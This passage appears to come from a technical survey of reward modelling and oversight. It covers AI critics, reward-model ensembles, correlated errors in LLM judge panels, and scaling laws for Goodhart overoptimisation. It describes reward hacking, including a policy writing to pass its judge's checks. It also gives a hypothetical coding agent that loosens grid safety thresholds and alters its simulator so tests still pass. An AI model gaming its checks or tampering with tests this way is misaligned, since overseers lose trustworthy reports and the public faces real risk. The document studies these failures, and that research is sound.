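Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference in the only experiment that measured whether people chose correctly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick that one without running any code. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, since they had sampled a great many solutions to find pairs that would fool a person, but only one critique for each. They also never trained a policy on labels that people had made with a critic's help, so the benefit to the final system is an assumption. They acknowledge that it may not hold, because a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones.

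### A reviewer that programmers will listen to

CriticGPT saw only the user's request and a short program written in reply when it reviewed code. By late 2025 OpenAI had trained a successor that can read a whole codebase and run programs (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). The new model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and as of October 2025 it also reviewed more than 100,000 external ones a day.

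The team tuned this reviewer for precision (the share of its complaints that are right) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs it finds), on the grounds that programmers ignore a noisy tool. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug then saves time on average if its chance of being right exceeds about 21%. A style comment that would save only five minutes gives no net saving, even when the critic is certain.

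Trębacz and colleagues accept a more sensitive checker in training than in code review, because no programmer has to read its false alarms. The checker can also use extra information about the task during training. They warn against using one model for both training and review, because a policy that trains too hard against the checker may learn a cautious or stylised way of writing code that makes later review less effective.

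OpenAI reports that programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This measures acceptance, which isn't quite the same as correctness, because the programmer may also be wrong and often makes the change with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they might share blind spots. To look for these, OpenAI compared the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex with its comments on code written by people. Comments led to a change 46% of the time when Codex had written all the code and 53% of the time when people had written it, which OpenAI reads as similar effectiveness. However, neither figure would include bugs that the model can't avoid writing and also can't detect.

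### Several reward models, one score

A critic leaves the verdict to someone else. In an ensemble, several reward models each score the answer, and a rule combines their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three such rules: take the average, take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. Suppose five reward models score three letters to the dizzy patient:

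| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A, sound and plain | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Letter B, fluent but odd | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, −0.4 | 1.40 | −0.4 | 0.58 |
| Letter C, a vague numbered list | 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.86 | 1.8 | 1.86 |

Averaging picks B over A, because four high scores outweigh one low one. The two cautious rules pick A, because they treat the disagreement over B as a sign that the reward models' scores for it are unreliable. They can also reject a good letter because one faulty reward model gives it a low score.

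The developer has to put the five models' scores on a common scale before applying any rule, because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. If one model's scores all ran ten points lower than the rest, a rule that takes the lowest score would always use that model's, and the other four would have no effect.

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human error. With best-of-n selection, the cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and raised the gold reward by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

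This stops working with letter C, which wins under every rule because all five reward models give numbered lists high scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this kind of failure in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained reward models that did about equally well on familiar answers but gave very different scores once a policy's answers had drifted. Ensembles helped with such errors. They helped more when their members were pretrained separately, which is expensive, than when the members differed only in the last stage of training. But some kinds of reward hacking survived in every ensemble. For example, policies trained for helpfulness drifted towards lists, and every member rewarded them.

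The two studies' results are consistent. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model supplied the labels, some of which were then randomly reversed, so the data contained no human habit for all the members to learn. Members trained on real preference data learn from the same labellers. If those labellers favoured lists, the reward models will all favour lists too, and a penalty on disagreement won't correct that.

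### Nine judges and two effective votes

The hope behind juries is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if an odd number of voters choose between two options, each independently and each with the same probability $p$ above one half of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Adding voters raises that probability towards certainty. (If $p$ is below one half, adding voters lowers it towards zero.) For nine voters the probability is

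$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{9-j}$$

If judges err independently and each is right 68% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 76% of the time and a majority vote of nine about 87%, so it seems a developer could get a very good judge by combining enough mediocre ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine language models with their majority vote. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On 1,000 items from the main dataset, MNLI, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, the best judge scored 71.8% and the majority vote scored 72.0%.

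Kohli simulated a panel of judges with the same error patterns who made their mistakes independently. This panel scored 94.0%. That is higher than the 87% above mainly because there are three labels here, so wrong votes can split between two of them and the right answer can win with fewer than five votes.

The missing 22 points come from judges failing on the same items. For each judge, Kohli listed its errors as ones and its correct answers as zeros, and calculated the correlation between every two lists. It would be 0 if one judge's mistakes said nothing about another's, and 1 if both failed on exactly the same items. The mean correlation, $\phi$, was 0.391. If the errors of $k$ judges have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

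$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\phi\bigr)$$

while $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Five judges provide about 1.96 effective votes, and adding more judges like these can't raise the total above $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. The same arithmetic applies to averaging reward models.

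Unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous label would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

One objection is that some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so judges who make the same "error" may have chosen a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't. Kohli's results on easier items partly answer this. Where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers to a prompt, the figure was 1.99.

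### Attempts to recover the missing votes

Picking judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different ones, and the most closely matched pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2% and raised the correlation to 0.456.

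More sophisticated ways of counting votes also achieved little. One estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another weights votes by each judge's known accuracy. Across four datasets, methods like these closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Another method, which weights votes using the correlations between judges' errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote elsewhere.

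### Better than a typical judge

The earlier *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It reported that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets and cost less.

Kohli says the results differ because the earlier work compared the panel with a typical judge, while he compared it with the best one. In his data, the panel beat its average member on MNLI by 4.5 points but its best member by only 0.2. A large model that a developer picks for its reputation counts as a typical judge here, because it may not be the best one for the task.

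The best judge also varies by dataset. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third. On SNLI, which has the same task but different sentences, Claude came first with 84.2%, compared with 77.7% for the panel. Developers can't know which judge to pick if they have no correct answers to test on, and using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. If they do have correct answers, they can look for the best judge, and may find that adding the other eight votes only makes the results worse.

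### Juries that mark against a rubric

Kohli's judges mostly classified sentences, which is quite different from grading a letter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests a more similar task. It uses 5,003 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion, all with human marks, from seven public benchmarks covering chemistry answers, medical chats, learners' essays and dialogue. Three recent language models judged each pair: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers formed a jury by taking the median of the three marks, or the majority on yes-or-no criteria.

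In the main runs, the jury did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the nine sets of material. It tied on one and trailed on the other eight, by as much as 12.8 points on the essays. The comparison favors the single judge because the researchers identified it using the same material they scored it on, whereas a developer who had to choose a judge in advance would sometimes pick a less accurate one.

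The study mainly examines a different kind of judge, a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch found that adding a decision model called Jev to a jury of language models as a fourth member never helped significantly. Although such a model might be expected to make different mistakes from the language models, the jury gave the same answer on 82 of Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers.

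Some of these shared errors may be disputes about the standard. Of the 84 errors, 72 were on items that several people had marked, and those people had disagreed on 62 of them. The judges also read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, so the raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' rubrics and that a jury therefore couldn't supply.

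A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, did differ from the other judges on the essays. One version matched the human mark 51.0% of the time, compared with 29.8% for Gemini, the best of the three language models. The researchers can't explain why. Decider is the sort of juror that Condorcet's argument calls for, but three judges who share a mistake would outvote it.

### Checking agreement against sources

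When judges disagree, a developer knows to look more closely, but a mistake they all share gives no such warning. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes a test for whether a panel's agreement deserves trust, and a rule for what to do if it doesn't. The panel has three small models that decide from memory whether a factual claim is true, and the danger is that all three will accept a false one.

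The developer first gives the panel a set of claims that are known to be false and records which ones each judge accepts. The panel counts as high-risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- The mean correlation between the judges' misses is above 0.15.
- All three judges accept the same false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent judges would. If each accepts 40% of false claims, independent judges would all accept 6.4% of them, so an observed rate of 16% would be 2.5 times the expected one.
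- Chance is an unlikely explanation. When a program shuffles each judge's misses among the claims at random, fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce as many unanimous mistakes.

If the panel is high-risk, the same three judges review every claim the majority accepted again, this time with a trusted source to read. Claims the majority rejected stay rejected.

Zhou and Lin tested this on true statements from a fact-checking dataset, which they had made false by changing a number or a name. From memory, the panel accepted 42.7% of the claims with a false number and 11.9% of those with a false name. With the routing rule, it accepted none. Checking only the claims on which the judges had disagreed still left acceptance rates of 20.1% and 3.5%, because claims that every judge had wrongly accepted were not checked.

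All of this comes from checking claims against sources. Whenever the test flags a panel, the rule requires checking every accepted claim, so the statistics are used only to determine whether the developer needs to do that. On one artificial set of self-contradictory claims, the panel passed the test each time. Skipping the source check there avoided looking up about 28% of the claims and let through an extra 0.4% of the false ones. Zhou and Lin don't claim to have shown that any panel is safe to trust on natural material, and their test doesn't guarantee any error rate. A panel that passes can also become unsafe later if it is given a different kind of false claim.

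The rule also rejects true claims. When judging from memory, the panel wrongly rejected about 40% of the true statements, and nobody rechecks rejections. Imperfect sources make this worse. When a simple keyword search supplied the evidence for scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to around 30%. For the letter to the patient, a trusted leaflet about the tablet could expose a false statement on side effects that three judges had all believed, but it wouldn't help them decide whether she will read to the end.

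## How much optimisation a learned judge withstands

Training moves a policy towards the answers its judge scores highest, which tend to include those the judge overrates most. Researchers usually discuss this problem under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Beyond this general warning, a developer deciding when to stop training needs to know how far the policy can move before its answers get worse, and how much further it could go with a larger judge or one trained on more comparisons.

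### A reward model in place of people

Measuring human preferences throughout training would require labellers to judge the answers again at every stage. Gao and colleagues avoided this in their 2022 experiment by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

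The labels contained no human inconsistency, so if the gold reward fell, it was because the proxy had copied its teacher imperfectly. One riddle from the paper shows this happening. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose from more and more answers:

| Number of answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
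|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among the first ten, but then scored worse answers even higher. The gold model was also wrong to score the pothole above the sponge. Gold reward in this experiment therefore means agreement with one reward model, and the experiment can't detect errors that this model shares with its proxies. Scores for single questions are erratic like this, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

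### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the policy's distance from the starting model. For best-of-n they could calculate the KL divergence from n with the formula given earlier. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 for an ordinary answer. The best of n answers has that value with density $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n makes the answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives the divergence:

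$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, compared with 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The curves are simplest in terms of $d$, the square root of the divergence. With the starting model's average reward set to zero, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the judge and the method. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, so the fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they settled on the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. They trust the other form less near the start, where its slope is infinite.

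The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-n, this means $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, where the reward is $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, it means $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the reward is $be^{a/b-1}$.

Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.16 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which a developer reaches by drawing about 1,400 letters per patient. The peak gain is one standard deviation of the gold reward. The gain returns to zero at $d = 5$, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion letters per patient. With numbers like these, a developer using best-of-n could waste effort and lose some quality but would never draw enough letters to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because training can continue.

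Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model to get the same gain. Best-of-n only picks among answers sampled from the starting model, whereas each training step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed. A divergence that is harmless for reinforcement learning could therefore be well past the point where the gold reward peaks for best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

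### Larger judges, more labels and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same across proxy sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect because $b$ appears in an exponent. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and the largest possible gain rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

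More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to improve. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, four passes reduced it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

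In a comparison of two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't find the judge's weaknesses sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by today's standards.

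### Noise shrinks the gain without reversing it

The simplest explanation for a disappointing gain is that the judge makes random errors. Let an answer's score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is an independent error. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. To find the expected quality of an answer with score $c$, split $V$ into a multiple of the score and a remainder, $V = kU + W$, and choose $k$ so that $W$ is uncorrelated with $U$. That requires

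$$k = \frac{\text{Cov}(V,U)}{\text{Var}(U)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

For normal variables, being uncorrelated means being independent, so the score carries no information about $W$, whose mean is zero. The expected quality is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = c] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,c$$

If quality and error vary equally, a letter that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A higher score still means a better letter on average, so noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall. Something else must cause the downturn.

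Gao and colleagues look for one in a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which a measure fails once someone optimises it:

| Kind of Goodhart effect | How it arises | Example for the patient's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The top letter is good, but less good than its score |
| Extremal | A pattern that held in the judge's training data breaks down beyond it | Longer letters were better up to one page, and the policy writes six |
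| Causal | The judge rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative letters tend to be long, so the policy adds words without adding information |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the judge | The policy works out what its judge checks and writes to pass those checks |

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal effect, and think that $b$ mostly measures it. If so, $b$ falls as the proxy grows because larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment didn't separate the four effects. They did not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial effect, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that are, so it is risky to apply constants from 2022 to a policy trained today.

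### The KL penalty as a remedy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a KL penalty from the reward acted like stopping training early. The penalised policy settled at some distance from the starting model, where it had the same gold reward as an unpenalised policy at that distance. Its proxy reward was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

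Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a small divergence guarantees that a high score reflects some real improvement. The answer depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, so very large values are rare but not negligible.

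Their proof constructs a policy that exploits these values. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the combined probability of all answers scoring above it to $1/t$, and scale the rest down to make room. A share $1/t$ of answers now scores at least $t$, which adds at least about 1 to the average score. If the starting model produced such answers with probability $q$, the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{q}$$

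The cost of this manoeuvre depends on how quickly $q$ shrinks:

| Threshold $t$ | Divergence if $q = 1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | Divergence if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold reduces the divergence needed for the same gain almost to zero. The construction can also add more than 1 to the average, so it can reach any average score within any divergence limit above zero. This fails with the light tail, because answers above a high threshold are so rare that making them common enough takes a large change to the policy.

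At the clinic, such a policy would write the usual letter 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise produce strange text with an enormous score. If true quality is light-tailed, so small a divergence can hardly change the average quality of the letters. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", because the score rises without limit while the average letter gets neither better nor worse.

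The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalty would let both the score and the divergence grow, and they are more worried about training that caps the divergence while the score keeps rising. A bounded reward rules out the problem, so a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't fail in this way. But bounding can be harmful. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

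Kwa and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. Since $U = V + X$, that factor splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the policy favours high quality exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect judge, and separately favours errors that raise the score. Weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

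Independence is a demanding condition. It is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors on answers within one unit of the average are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. These errors meet the weaker condition, but a very high score is much more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an excellent answer, so hard selection returns middling answers.

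The researchers also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave to text written by a chatbot. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for text that Starling would score highly. Writing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A search can't cover every possible text, but on this evidence neither model has the heavy tail the theorem requires.

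If reward models have light tails, independent errors can't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn an undeserved high score also make an answer worse. Padding a letter, for example, would raise its score from a judge that rewards length and make the patient less likely to reach the warning signs. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

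### The same hump without a reward model

DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

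As the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. The results therefore support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. With weak constraints, the policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, so even one full pass through the comparisons could be too much.

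The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy therefore comes with a larger judge, and a larger judge did help in the earlier experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a model can write only three letters, A, B and C, and starts out equally likely to write each. One nurse prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is lowest when they remain equally likely. A policy that writes A and B half the time each reaches that minimum, but so does one that almost always writes C, as long as A and B are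 equally rare. Real datasets compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a policy can shift probability to the many answers nobody compared. In a small artificial problem, the researchers saw all three methods shift probability to sequences that were not in the data.

A developer also can't find the peak by watching the training statistics. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of comparisons that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Adding a length correction didn't remove the decline.

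### Ten times the data for a tenth more gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the attainable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Moving the policy further from the starting model improves it when there is plenty of data, but a shortage of data limits the result. Past that limit, moving further gains nothing, however high the proxy score goes.

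The theory uses the model described earlier, in which answer qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random share $p$ of all answers relevant, and the policy has to pick a good one among them. The proof that no method can do better consists of two separate limits.

The first comes from the divergence. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity $f$ under a new policy is at most the divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take $f$ to be $s$ times the quality above average, for any positive number $s$. For a normal distribution, that logarithm is at most $s^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $s$ gives

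$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when $s = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. The comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and choosing any other answer gains nothing on average. Even a judge that scored every compared answer perfectly could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A slightly more careful calculation gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on the average gain.

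Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that comes close to the limit. It spends all $M$ comparisons on about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, comparing every pair to get a full ranking. The policy then picks the best relevant answer, or the best of a random subset if the divergence budget is tight. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the limit. The same growth rate holds when the labels contain errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

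In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers for each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

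A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't show whether the square root belongs there. The evidence for it is clearer with the larger proxies. The law also held, with a looser fit, when the researchers drew the labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them.

The returns on more data are small. Where data is the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by about 11%, a factor of $\sqrt{12.6/10.3}$. This estimate leaves out constants, including the intercept in the fitted lines, so the exact percentage would differ between judges.

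The close fit is somewhat puzzling, because all the test answers were new, and under the theory's independence assumption the comparisons would not have helped in choosing among them. The theory represents generalisation from old prompts to new ones only loosely, through $p$. The logarithmic relationship may well hold for reasons other than those in the proof. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real collection of prompts, a developer can't use the formula to calculate a safe divergence budget.

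The law also covers only the height of the peak. The judge in the proof scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. For such a judge, the average proxy score equals the average gold score, so optimising harder against it could stop raising the gold score but could never lower it. Trained reward models lack this property. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer would not have.

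### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

All these results concern answers that are worse than they could have been. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar model of independent outcomes to argue that a sufficiently capable agent would do far more damage. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

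They define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the value of skilfully pursuing an objective unrelated to those wishes. They assume the second is much worse, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $v$ between the two.

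The theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is close to the value of pursuing an unrelated objective, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor in front is there because the agent may be unable to attain that outcome, so the proxy has to identify enough alternatives that the agent can attain one of them.

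If $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A label that records which of two outcomes someone preferred carries at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons. That is a lot, but Skywork's collection kept 26 million. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

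It also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about any other. Reward models are useful because this is false. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into known groups of equal value, and replaces $p_{\text{att}}$ with the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this might not help much, because if one outcome is out of reach, similar ones may be too. But if the groups are broad enough that a capable agent can nearly always reach a good one, the factor in front shrinks towards 1.

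For the letter to the patient, that factor is already one if the judge scores only the text, because the policy can write any letter. The bound is then only a few bits and rules out very little. The argument is much stronger for agents that act over long periods in a world they only partly control.

The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. For weaker optimisation, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, with a gain at moderate distances and a loss further out. The law does not show how to find the level of optimisation at which to stop.

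Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Developers can instead collect fresh comparisons during training, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of what that is worth. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ with a newly trained judge, and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

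With $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it can't hold indefinitely, because it would imply unlimited improvement from ever shorter rounds.

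## Experiments that train models against language-model judges

When Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in 2022, the training judge was a reward model that returned a single number. In 2026 three groups ran comparable experiments with language models as judges. Each group kept a second standard out of training to check whether answers that scored higher were also better.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

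Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A language model graded the answers, and the reward was the weighted rubric score described earlier. In each subject, the researchers trained the policy once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, changing nothing else. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as a judge in both training and evaluation. The strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with public weights.

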